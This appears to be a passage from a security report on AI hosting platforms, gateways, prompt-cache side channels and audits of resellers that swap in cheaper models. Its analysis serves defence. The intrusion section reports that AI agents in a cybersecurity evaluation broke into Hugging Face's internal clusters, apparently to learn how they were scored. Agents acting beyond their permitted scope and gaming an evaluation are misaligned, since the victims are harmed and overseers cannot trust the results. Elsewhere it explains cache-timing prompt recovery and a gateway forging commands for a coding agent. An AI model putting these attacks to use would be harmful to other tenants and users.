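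Wiz's researchers found another flaw in Spaces, where Hugging Face customers host small applications. The running applications were well isolated, but the system that built them could reach a shared store of software images. From there the researchers could have replaced other customers' images with doctored ones. Wiz recommended preventing customers' code from using the identity of the machine it runs on and requiring a login for the image store. It says an attacker could have reached other customers' private models, though it doesn't report opening any. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the fixes and now uses Wiz's scanning product.

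Replicate, the second platform, also runs models that customers upload. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers gained full control of their own container, the isolated environment in which their model ran. They couldn't easily break out to the underlying machine, but the container shared a network with another program. That program had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue of customers' requests, which held their prompts and some details about the senders. The researchers had no password for the queue, but their privileges inside the container let them read the connection and insert commands into it.

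To avoid touching anyone else's data, Wiz attacked a second account of its own. It received that account's prompt and the model's answer, and showed that it could change the answer. Wiz adds that an attacker could have queried other customers' private models, though its test didn't go that far. This would have been unauthorised use of a model without theft of its weights. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it promptly. Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

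AI Core, a service from the business software company SAP, lets companies train and run models on their own data. In Wiz's *SAPwned*, the researchers began with an ordinary training job, which can run any code the customer chooses. A network filter separated the job from SAP's internal systems. After bypassing the filter, the researchers found that several of those systems required no login. One held training data and code, sorted by customer. Another, which installed software on the cluster, let the researchers make themselves administrators.

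With administrator access, Wiz's researchers could reach the credentials that customers had stored so that SAP AI Core could fetch their data from Amazon, Microsoft and other clouds. An attacker could have used these credentials to enter the customers' accounts on those clouds. SAP made its first fix in February 2024, but Wiz bypassed it 12 days later using two new flaws. SAP finished the repairs in May, and Wiz says that nobody compromised customer data.

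None of the three companies could have prevented the first step without giving up part of the service it sells. Their serious mistakes were letting a customer's code reach a machine's identity, an unencrypted queue, and internal systems that trusted anything on their network.

### A storage name that anyone could claim

Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a 2026 attack on Vertex AI that needed no access to the victim's project. When a customer uploads a model, Google's programming library first puts it in temporary storage. If the customer didn't specify a location, the library built a storage name from the project's ID and region. A stranger could work out that name and, because storage names are unique across Google's cloud, claim it first. The library checked whether storage with that name existed, but not who owned it.

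The victim's model would then go to the attacker, who had about 2.5 seconds to replace it before Vertex AI read the file. In Unit 42's test, an automated program replaced it in under 1.5 seconds. When the victim deployed the replacement, the attacker's code ran and collected a token. In the test, that token could also read models from other deployments in the same environment. The attack worked only if the victim hadn't already used the default storage in that region.

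Google added a random part to the name in March 2026 and an ownership check in April. Customers have to update the library themselves. The Hacker News (2026) points out that old copies may remain in notebooks and training systems as well as in production.

It was the second such flaw in Vertex AI that year. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the first, which was in a feature for tracking experiments. Outsiders could have used it to run code across tenant boundaries and to steal or poison models. Google had patched it by February, and the entry lists no known exploitation.

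### One signing key for every Cosmos DB account

Cosmos DB is Microsoft's general-purpose cloud database. Microsoft's own services, including the AI assistant Copilot, keep data in it. Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, published in July 2026, describes a flaw that put the databases of all Cosmos DB customers at risk.

Here the customer's code took the form of a database query. Cosmos DB translated queries in one of its query languages into executable code, and a gap in the restrictions on that code let the researchers take control of a server that runs queries for many tenants. To do its work, the server had access to a signing key that could be used to retrieve the main key of any Cosmos DB account, in any region. A main key lets its holder read and change everything in the account.

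The signing key also gave access to a directory of accounts, where an attacker could look up a particular organisation's databases. Blocking public internet access to a database did not protect it, because the compromised server enforced that setting. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an email attack that used a signing key with a similar defect, in that it worked for customers it should never have covered.

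Microsoft blocked the access route within 48 hours of Wiz's report in November 2025, but took until July 2026 to replace the design in every region. Microsoft says it reviewed its access logs extensively, found no unauthorised activity except the researchers' tests, and concluded that nobody had accessed customer data.

Wiz lists Copilot's data as potentially exposed but doesn't report opening it. A flaw like this could leak users' conversations without giving anyone permission to use a model. If a provider kept its records of who may use which models in such a database, though, an intruder who could edit them might approve an account for a restricted model.

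### Gateways and chat front ends

An organisation that shares one set of provider keys among its employees must also enforce limits between those employees. LiteLLM, the gateway involved in the Mercor breach, can issue each employee a separate key without revealing the provider keys. The flaws below are separate from the compromise that led to that breach.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains how an ordinary user could become an administrator. Users can create their own keys and list the LiteLLM functions that each key can call. The list is meant only to restrict the key. LiteLLM used the list at two points, and at one of them it allowed any listed function without checking whether the user's role included it. A user could therefore gain an administrator's functions by listing them. NVD's *CVE-2026-47101* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes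 the same missing check.

With the new key, the user could edit their own record and set their role to administrator. LiteLLM checked that the record was theirs, but not which parts of it they changed. A third flaw let them run code on the server. They could then read every stored provider key and all the prompts and answers that passed through it.

They could also change the answers. Obsidian Security demonstrated this on a developer who used Claude Code through a compromised gateway. When the developer typed a greeting, the gateway returned a forged command that gave the researchers control of the developer's computer. An attacker in this position does more damage than someone who steals a key, because the agent runs whatever the gateway returns.

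BerriAI, which develops LiteLLM, received the report on 19 February 2026 and closed the most direct path to running code within a week. The researchers then waited about six weeks without a reply, and BerriAI completed the fixes on 25 April.

The LiteLLM executives Dholakia and Jaffer disclosed another flaw that an attacker could use without an account in *Security Update*. A specially written request could reach the gateway's database through the code that checks whether a key is valid. How much an attacker could read depended on each installation's settings. The company advised anyone whose gateway was open to outsiders to examine the database's history.

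A flaw in Open WebUI comes closest to unauthorised use of a restricted model. Open WebUI is a chat front end that an organisation can run for its own staff, and its administrators can limit a model to certain people or groups. According to the advisory in GitLab's database, the main route for requests enforced these limits, but a second route checked only that the user had logged in, so any user could reach any model on the system by naming it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44556* (2026) lists the flaw as fixed in version 0.9.0 and includes a May assessment that records no exploitation.

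### What the tests exposed

The findings fall into four groups by what an attacker could reach. Several appear more than once, because an attacker could often use stolen credentials to reach the rest.

| What was exposed | Findings |
|---|---|
| Data | Files in Vertex AI projects and SAP AI Core; prompts and answers at Replicate and in LiteLLM; potentially every database in Cosmos DB |
| Private models | Customers' models and adapters in Vertex AI; potentially customers' models at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP |
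| Credentials | Service account tokens in Vertex AI; secrets at Hugging Face; customers' cloud credentials at SAP; account keys in Cosmos DB; provider keys in LiteLLM |
| Use of a restricted model | Open WebUI only, where the customer had set the restriction |

No public test shows an outsider using a model that its provider restricts, but the Open WebUI flaw could have allowed this indirectly. If a company approved to use Mythos had connected it to Open WebUI for a small security team, every employee with a login could have used the model, and Anthropic would have seen only requests from an approved customer. Neither record of the flaw mentions such a case.

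The gap in the evidence is little reason to trust the providers' own checks. Most of these researchers tested platforms that host customers' models or data, not whether a frontier provider would serve a restricted model to the wrong tenant. Providers may have commissioned such tests and kept the results private. The xAI key and the access to Mythos Preview came to light through real incidents, and at least the xAI key clearly gave access to unreleased models.

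### From a flaw to an intrusion

In most of the cases above, there is no sign that anyone besides the researchers used the flaw, although that depends on what the owner logged and how carefully someone read the logs. Hugging Face, however, has had two real intrusions.

The first became public in early June 2024, about two months after Wiz's findings. Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* says the company detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that an intruder had reached some of the secrets stored there. It revoked some of its own tokens, emailed their owners and advised users to replace any key or token. It couldn't revoke users' keys to other services, such as OpenAI's.

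Hugging Face didn't say how the intruder got in, so nothing public connects the intrusion to the flaws Wiz had found. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, caution that the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took every secret or misused any. Hugging Face afterwards improved how it stored the secrets and removed tokens that belonged to whole organisations, which made token use easier to trace. But Kenney and colleagues, whose company makes a credential vault, acknowledge that a vault doesn't reduce a token's excess permissions.

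The second intrusion followed much the same path as the 2024 tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July a malicious dataset ran code on a machine processing it. The attacker took control of the machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. When it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the attacker had reached customers' data. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

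AI agents carried out the whole attack, in many thousands of separate actions. Hugging Face didn't know at the time which model they ran on. They turned out to be OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

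## Experiments on caches shared between customers

Data can also leak between tenants even when every access rule works and nobody runs code in another tenant's environment. Model servers cache part of the computation from earlier requests and reuse it. If tenants share a cache, one tenant's answer may arrive faster because of what another tenant has sent.

### How a fast answer gives away a prompt

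Before a model writes its first word, it processes the whole prompt and computes numbers for each token (a fragment of text, not a credential). These numbers depend on the token and everything before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text produce the same numbers for that beginning. The server can store these numbers in a prefix cache and reuse them for later prompts. If the first word differs, the server can't reuse anything. According to OpenAI, its cache stores only these numbers, not the text.

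Suppose a server processes 10,000 prompt tokens a second and everything else takes 50 milliseconds. The first word of the answer to a 2,000-token prompt then arrives after 250 milliseconds. If the first 1,900 tokens are already in the cache, the server has only 100 left to process, and the first word arrives after 60 milliseconds, a reduction of 76%. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that caching can reduce the time to the first token by up to 80% and the cost of input by up to 90%.

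Suppose a law firm uses a confidential 1,900-token template, and a rival with a copy sends the same text from its own account. If the response starts after only 60 milliseconds, someone who shares the cache has recently used the template. Many services report how many tokens came from the cache, so the rival doesn't need to time the response.

A cache hit only confirms a guess, so to recover unknown text, an attacker has to extend a known beginning one piece at a time. Checking each piece separately takes far fewer guesses than trying to guess the whole text at once. For example, eight words with four options each make 65,536 possible sequences, but an attacker who can check each word in turn needs at most 32 guesses.

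### Attacks on test servers

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described an early attack of this kind, PROMPTPEEK. They tested it on the open-weight model Llama2-13B, running on one GPU with SGLang, an open-source program for serving a model to many users. The attacker had an ordinary account but knew how the server ordered its queue. SGLang gave priority to requests with the longest match in the cache, so the order of the answers showed the attacker which guess at another user's prompt was right.

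The attack succeeded in 99% of cases when the attacker knew a prompt's template and wanted the user's details, in 98% when the attacker knew the details and wanted the template, and in 95% with no prior knowledge. These figures count partial recovery as success. With no prior knowledge, the attacker recovered 81% of the text on average. The attacker fully recovered only 56 of 180 prompts from the site PromptBase.

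Prior knowledge greatly reduced the number of requests the attack needed. For a prompt with blanks for gender, age, weight and height, 60 requests recovered all four values. The fragment "Frank", from "Frankish Kingdom", took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. The attack became less effective when more than 200 people were using the server, each sending a request about every four minutes, because new requests pushed old entries out of memory. Wu and colleagues didn't test a public cloud, where a guess may reach a different machine from the one that holds the victim's text.

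Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OptiLeak* that the high costs in earlier studies made the risk look smaller than it is. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to guess more efficiently, especially for specialist terms.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured response times on vLLM, another open-source serving program. The gap between a cache hit and a miss grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and it shrank on faster GPUs. When many requests arrived each second, queueing delays hid the gap almost completely.

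Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found that an attacker can also learn whether a guess hit the cache by timing other requests. A hit frees time on the server, so requests queued behind it start sooner. The attacker can queue its own requests behind the guess and see when they finish. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

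Sun and Xiao then replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on a single vLLM server, at up to half its capacity. The attacker had a few ordinary accounts, stayed within normal rate limits and knew the text to test for. Sun and Xiao report accuracy as an "advantage", the attacker's chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of the same answer when it isn't, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A single test had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Timing the response to the guess itself gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text.

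An attacker who tests many unlikely texts would still get false alarms. If only one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, Sun and Xiao's measurements imply only that at least 14% of positive results would be correct. With four servers taking requests in turn, a single test for a 1,024-token text had an advantage of only 0.02 to 0.11, because the guess usually reached the wrong server. They didn't test any commercial service, and their attack can confirm that a known text is in the cache but can't reconstruct an unknown one.

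### How providers divide their caches

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked 17 API providers for caches shared within one account, within an organisation or among all customers. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that several shared one cache among all their customers. Most have since separated their caches by account or organisation, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026).

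OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* states that only members of the same organisation can use a shared cache. Of the other rows below, the one for Groq and Fireworks is based on Fahey, and the rest are based on Pennas and colleagues.

| Service | Who shares a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation |
| Anthropic's own API | One workspace |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | One subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | One account or organisation |
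| Google Vertex AI | One project |
| Groq and Fireworks | One organisation |
| vLLM, run by its user | Everyone on the server, unless the operator changes the default |

Anthropic used to share caches across a whole organisation, and Sun and colleagues report that it still does for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. OpenAI caches by default, but caching is optional at Anthropic. The customer turns it on with a setting in the request in the example in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*.

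An attacker has more time to find a cache entry that lasts longer. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI sets a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes, or 12 hours for customers who pay more to store the entry. These models also match prompts only at set points, usually the end of a message. That probably makes guessing one word at a time much harder, because a guess has to match everything up to the next point.

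### Relays and gateways that merge customers

A provider can separate customers only if it can tell them apart. OpenRouter, a legitimate relay to many providers' models, normally sends requests under its own credentials, so the provider sees all of OpenRouter's customers as a single organisation.

In November and December 2025, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks with pairs of accounts and random 4,096-token prompts. None shared a cache between accounts that connected directly, but all three showed some sharing between accounts that connected through OpenRouter. At Groq, every answer that reported a cached-token count showed a match with the other account's text. Fireworks reported no counts, but it answered repeated text significantly faster (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵).

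The evidence for OpenAI was weaker, with matches in 4.8% of requests, against the 50% threshold Fahey had set for detecting sharing from such counts. But the prompts were random, so even a few matches between accounts are hard to explain without a shared cache. The sharing disappeared at all three providers when customers used their own provider keys through OpenRouter. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but didn't reply when Fahey sent an invitation.

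Using a customer's own key also changes which capacity and route the request gets, so Fahey's comparison doesn't prove that the shared credential was the cause. Sun and colleagues changed one factor at a time. At one provider, two customers under the same credential and the same cache label could read each other's entries in all five trials. When only the credential or only the label was changed, they couldn't do so in any trial.

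They also tested five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM. Each gateway gave its customers separate keys, but by default none used the customer's identity to choose the provider credential. In the test, one customer sent a long random text, a second customer sent the same text, the first repeated it, and the second sent something unrelated. OpenAI reported 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 cached tokens for these four requests. The cached tokens on the second request showed the leak, because the second customer had never sent the text before. All five gateways leaked in this way with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

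The customer's identity can also get lost later in a request's path. In one gateway, the code for one type of request gave each customer a separate cache label. The code for another type passed on whatever label the customer had sent, so two customers who sent the same label shared a cache. When a request passed through two gateways, the second could overwrite a label that the first had set correctly. A company therefore can't assume that a whole gateway is safe when only one route through it has passed a test.

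OpenRouter still had the problem in the summer of 2026. Sun and colleagues selected 28 closed models from one week of its rankings and found cache reads between accounts on 12 of them. One model showed none on the route they tested, 11 gave no clear result, and they didn't test the other four. The 12 affected models carried about a third of the traffic to the 28 models and 7% of all OpenRouter's traffic. These figures are shares of total traffic, not estimates of how much leaked. Every test used the same pair of accounts.

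On one commercial relay, Sun and colleagues also recovered eight consecutive words sent from a second account they controlled. Each word was one of four known options, and the demonstration took 258 requests, including checks. With 2,048 options for each word, the same method would take 98,370 requests. They found no commercial service where they could reliably recover arbitrary text.

Relays can't easily give every customer a separate cache. Anthropic's *Workspaces* lists a limit of 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with more than 100 customers in one organisation has to make some of them share a workspace. OpenAI creates additional organisations only on request.

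OpenAI now also lets a customer attach a label to each request, and recommends a different label for each end user to help prevent this kind of probing. Fahey had described the label as only a hint about which server to use. In tests by Sun and colleagues, cache sharing stopped when the gateway derived the label from the customer's identity and resumed when customers chose matching labels themselves. A relay should therefore set the label itself. However, OpenAI's documentation mostly describes the label as separating "cache accounting" and doesn't guarantee that response times reveal nothing.

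### Defences and their costs

The surest defence is to stop tenants from sharing cache entries. An operator can give each tenant its own cache, or use a different secret value, called a salt, to calculate each tenant's cache keys (the identifiers of stored entries). The same text then has a different cache key for each tenant, so one tenant's request never matches another's entry. vLLM supports salts, but the operator has to supply them.

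Separating caches prevents reuse between customers, which matters most for coding agents because many customers' requests start with the same long public instructions. Sun and colleagues modelled this using real conversations placed after such instructions, and found that full separation made input 2.3 to 3.1 times as expensive as full sharing. Adding the salt only where the private text began raised the cost by about 2%. This approach works only if the operator correctly identifies what is public, and an attacker can still learn that somebody used the public part.

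CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, also keeps some sharing. It records who created each cache entry. When a different user first reuses an entry, the system allows this but flags the entry. After that, other users can't reuse the cache for the owner's text beyond that point. In tests, CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches for each user.

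Pennas and colleagues acknowledge that a secret remains exposed if it is in the first block of a prompt or if an attacker guesses it correctly on the first try. They estimate that the system protects about 96% of prompts that contain sensitive information. But Sun and Xiao's attack needs only a first correct guess, and it detected the first match with an advantage of 0.98. The flags leaked too, because they change how much of a later request the server can reuse.

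CacheSolidarity can also switch its protection off when heavy traffic hides the timing gap. Sun and Xiao's results suggest this is risky, because the requests behind a guess can reveal whether it was right even when its own response time doesn't. They left the protection on throughout their tests, so they haven't shown an attack that exploits switching it off.

| Defence | What another tenant can still learn | Cost |
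|---|---|---|
| Separate cache or salt for each tenant | Nothing about another tenant's text from cache hits | Input costs 2.3 to 3.1 times as much in one model |
| Salt only after public text | Whether someone used the public text | Input costs 1.7 to 2.5% more in the same model |
| Delay on cache hits only | Whether a text is cached, with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 | The tenant loses the faster answer |
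| Random delay on every answer | Less as the delay grows, with an advantage of 0.1 at the delays listed | 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer on average |
| CacheSolidarity | First correct guesses, and information from the flags | Performance within 5 to 10% of full sharing |

### How far a provider can hide cache hits

If a provider delays a cache hit until it looks like a miss, it still does less work than for a real miss. Sun and Xiao's attack defeats this defence because the time saved goes to the next requests in the queue. Random delays added to every answer have to be at least about ten times as long as the time shift they hide, because an attacker can average over several requests.

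Sun and Xiao also prove that, in any design, limiting what an attacker can learn limits the time that sharing can save. Suppose *k* other accounts have sent the same text as a tenant, and no single test for that text gives an attacker an advantage above ε. Replacing the text in those accounts' requests with random text, one account at a time, changes the probabilities of what the tenant observes by at most ε per account, and so by at most *k*ε in total. After the last replacement, there is no copy left for the tenant to benefit from. If the tenant's waiting time can range over *R* seconds, sharing can therefore have saved it at most *R* × *k* × ε seconds on average.

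With a range of one second, five other accounts and an allowed advantage of 0.01, a tenant can save at most 1 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 seconds. With 100 accounts, the limit is one second, which is the full range and so no restriction. The result is therefore most restrictive for texts that few accounts share, which are also the most likely to be private. If the provider allows no leakage, tenants within the rate limits gain nothing from each other's text, however many accounts share it.

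The provider can still keep the saving for itself by holding each answer until exactly when it would have been ready without sharing and leaving the GPU idle in between. But it knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a safety margin to every step that might contain a hit. In Sun and Xiao's example of a server with a constant backlog, these margins use up the time saved by one 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another, supplied by whichever business knows who belongs to each group.

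### What an attacker could gain

A prefix cache works for one model at a time, so an attacker can test it only through an account that can already use that model. The caches leak information about other people's prompts, but none of these experiments gave anyone access to a restricted model or let them bill their usage to another customer.

Prompts can contain sensitive information. Pennas and colleagues found personal details in 19 to 76% of prompts in four public collections, though their software also counts names of public figures. An attacker could gain unauthorised access by recovering an API key that someone had pasted into a prompt, but guessing the whole of a long random key is practically impossible. None of the experiments recovered a working credential.

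A stolen credential may make a cache leak possible even if a provider separates caches by organisation, because a thief who uses an organisation's key shares a cache with its employees. The thief could test whether they had recently sent a particular document, even if the key gave no access to stored files. No public report describes such an attack. A separate salt for each tenant wouldn't prevent it, because the thief's requests would get the same salt as the victim's.

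## Audits of resellers: what their buyers receive

An advertisement for Claude or GPT access is weak evidence that buyers get it. A relay's operator can charge for a frontier model and send the requests to a cheaper one, a practice known as model substitution. Investigators of the criminal trade mostly had to rely on sellers' claims about which models they offered. Auditors check for substitution by sending the same questions to the relay and the official service and comparing the answers.

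### How answers identify a model

Auditors look at how a model performs rather than asking its name, because a relay can add a hidden instruction that tells a cheap model to call itself Claude.

The simplest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A much lower score through the relay than through the official API means that the relay's buyers get something worse, though not necessarily a different model. The same model scores lower if the relay limits its reasoning or cuts off part of a long prompt. A similar score doesn't prove that the model is the same, because a cheaper model may do about as well on easy questions.

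Fingerprinting relies on differences in how models answer questions. The tool LLMmap sends eight set questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) uses questions about obscure facts at the limit of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which GPT-5.4 gives as 126°C. A wrong answer is as useful as a right one if the model gives it consistently and other models don't.

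Other tests compare the two services' answers as a whole and estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. These tests don't require a library of known models, but they can't identify which model was substituted.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests models by asking for random numbers, because language models are bad at choosing randomly and each produces some numbers more often than others. Suppose an auditor asks the official service thousands of times for a number from 1 to 10, and 60% of the answers are 7, while a cheaper model answers 7 only 20% of the time. The auditor then asks a relay 100 times and gets 30 sevens. The genuine model should give about 60, and chance would typically move that by √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 5. The shortfall of 30 is six times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

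The auditor can also estimate the share *s* of requests that the relay diverted to the cheaper model. The expected share of sevens is 0.6 × (1 − *s*) + 0.2 × *s*, and setting this equal to 0.3 gives *s* = 0.75.

That estimate is right only if the auditor assumes the right substitute. A third model that answers 7 in 30% of cases would produce the same result if it handled every request. A small sample can also mislead the auditor, because the genuine model would give three or fewer sevens in ten answers about 5% of the time. If the relay diverted only one request in ten, the auditor would expect 56 sevens in 100 answers instead of 60, and would need roughly a thousand questions to detect the difference reliably. The real method, called IRIS, also asks for longer random strings and measures 179 features of them to get more information from each answer.

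### Shadow APIs in research papers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched the code behind papers from two 2024 AI conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model over a network, 21 used at least one unofficial service. The team then traced those services' addresses to other projects and found 17 unofficial services in 187 papers.

The paper calls these resellers shadow APIs. They sell access under their own credentials, including in places where the official provider doesn't sell it, and they don't disclose where they send requests. Individuals whose identity nobody could verify ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the team finished writing.

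The team tested three of the services between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On questions from a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through all three shadow APIs. The largest gap was 47.21 percentage points. On competition mathematics, one service's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below the official one. Another service averaged 2.64 points below the official models in science and mathematics.

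LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 combinations, or 46%, to a model other than the advertised one.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Services |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering | 2 |
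| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324, a dated version from the same family | 1 |

Only six of the 11 mismatches involve a weaker model, the kind a dishonest seller would choose. Four involve a newer or larger model from the same company, and it is hard to see how that would save a seller money.

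Even the most striking matches are doubtful. The two services whose GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 in competition mathematics. A model as small as GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to score that high; Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3% on the same test. Either the fingerprint was wrong, or the services sent the mathematics problems to a better model than the one that answered LLMmap's questions.

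Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, passed the identity check at all three services, even though its scores on the medical questions fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. That would also explain why all three services scored almost the same, though a shared supplier might explain it too.

Studies disagree on how often LLMmap raises false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six services they had set up themselves and measured a false-alarm rate of 3%. Fang and colleagues compared 16 models with themselves, and LLMmap wrongly reported a substitution for five. At that rate, about seven of the 24 combinations would have failed even if every seller had been honest. However, all eight official models passed in the shadow API study, which would have about a 5% chance of happening if the tool were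 wrong that often. The true rate is probably between the two.

A separate statistical test found that the shadow APIs differed from the official service in 40 of 66 comparisons. They clearly didn't reproduce the official models, but the 46% figure is a poor estimate of how often they swapped one model for another.

### Later audits

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026), presented at that year's Internet Measurement Conference, examines ten commercial services. The paper calls them gateways, but they work as relays because they sell access to other companies' models. The team trained a classifier for each of 24 models on official answers to 55 questions, then measured the share of each relay's answers that the classifier recognised.

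It recognised 97% of the official GPT-5's answers. Of the nine relays that sold GPT-5, five scored 89% or more, and the others scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. A middling score could mean that a relay sends some requests elsewhere or changes every request slightly.

The team also held 25-turn conversations in which the model had to remember a job and a favourite toy. The official GPT-4o passed the last memory check in all five runs, but the model served by one relay passed in only two. That relay may have used a weaker model or dropped the start of the conversation to save tokens. Eight of the ten relays charged exactly what their published prices implied for GPT-4o, while one charged 8% more and another 63% more.

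Substitution seems to be more common for expensive models. Fang and colleagues tested 42 combinations of relay and model across 11 relays, and 12 differed from the official service. Ten of the 12 involved Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none involved GPT-5.4. Seven relays sold Claude at two prices. The cheaper version of Opus failed at five of them and the more expensive one at one. In the shadow API study, by contrast, price didn't predict how far accuracy fell, but with only 24 combinations, a link could easily have gone undetected.

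The most recent audit covers models near the current frontier. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both in October 2026. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version could answer but cheaper models tended to miss, and asked each question five times.

Nine of the 20 relays differed from the official service on at least one model. They were seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result suggests a link with price but doesn't establish one. The worst relay answered 41% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official model.

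Another relay scored 42% on Opus 5. In the second round it charged $1.25 per million input tokens for that model and $1.50 for Astra, compared with the list prices of $5 and $10 that Fang and colleagues had recorded in September. The relay could have offered such discounts by substituting a cheaper model or by using stolen or promotional accounts. The poor answers point to substitution for at least some requests.

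Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the original 36 combinations. Nine differed from the official service in both rounds, five only in the first and two only in the second. Some of these seven changes were small movements around the threshold, but others were large. One relay's Astra went from 24 points below the official score to 3 points below. Another relay's Astra matched the official score in the first round and fell 25 points below it in the second. Its answers sometimes stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't yet been awarded and were sometimes correct, so part of the relay's traffic was probably going to an older model.

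Poor answers can have other causes. One relay wrapped requests in instructions for a coding tool, which may have confused the model. Another refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, but its other answers were about as good as the official ones.

A clean result is also weak evidence that a reseller is honest. Wu and colleagues mixed real Astra answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. Their test detected the mixture in only 4% of simulations when a quarter of the answers came from Luna, and 78% when half did. They consider these figures optimistic because they had used some of the same Luna answers to choose the questions.

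### Tool permissions and billed tokens

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are requests from the model for the user's program to do something, such as run a command. A relay can alter these requests, much as the compromised gateway did in Obsidian Security's test.

Wu and colleagues sent requests that explicitly forbade tool calls. In the first round, four relays still returned a total of 30 tool calls, 24 of them from one relay. The official services returned none. The calls named a dummy tool that did nothing, and none appeared in the second round. They may have been translation errors rather than attacks. The team also found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to coding and set-up questions. But its requests were short and contained no secrets, so an operator waiting for something worth stealing would have had no reason to act.

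Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens per request than the testers had sent. For one question that the official Astra service counted as 36 tokens, three relays reported about 4,416. The relays may have added hidden instructions or inflated the count. Three of the five reported exactly 4,224 cached tokens for that question, which suggests that they used the same software or supplier.

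The team could compare charges with account balances at six relays, and at all six the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent. Only one of these relays was also among the five with large surpluses. Its customers paid for the extra tokens, but 4,224 of them cost less than a tenth of a cent at the relay's price for cached input. A buyer who checks only the price per token would miss this kind of overcharge.

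### What the buyers gained

When a relay substitutes a cheaper model, the buyer doesn't gain the frontier capability, so sales figures and customer counts overstate how many people have access to a frontier model. They also overstate distillation of frontier models, because someone who collects answers through such a relay may be training on the output of a model that anyone can download.

The overstatement is probably not enormous. In the first round of the October audit, 22 of the 36 combinations showed no clear difference from the official service, as did 30 of the 42 that Fang and colleagues tested. Many buyers evidently get the real model at least part of the time. Even if a relay diverts half its requests, someone who needs only one dangerous answer can keep asking until the real model responds.

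The shadow APIs didn't consistently weaken the models' safeguards. When Zhang and colleagues tried known jailbreaks, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers through all three shadow APIs than through the official service. GPT-5-mini gave slightly more harmful answers through one of them, but only with one type of jailbreak.

None of these audits covered a restricted model. Outsiders would struggle to audit one because they would need to compare the reseller's answers with answers from the official service, which only approved customers can collect. A seller who claims to offer Mythos therefore runs little risk of a buyer proving otherwise.

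When a relay passes requests to the real model, the provider can't tell which of the relay's customers sent them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that each request arrives under the credential of an account from the relay's pool.

### Whose accounts the relays use

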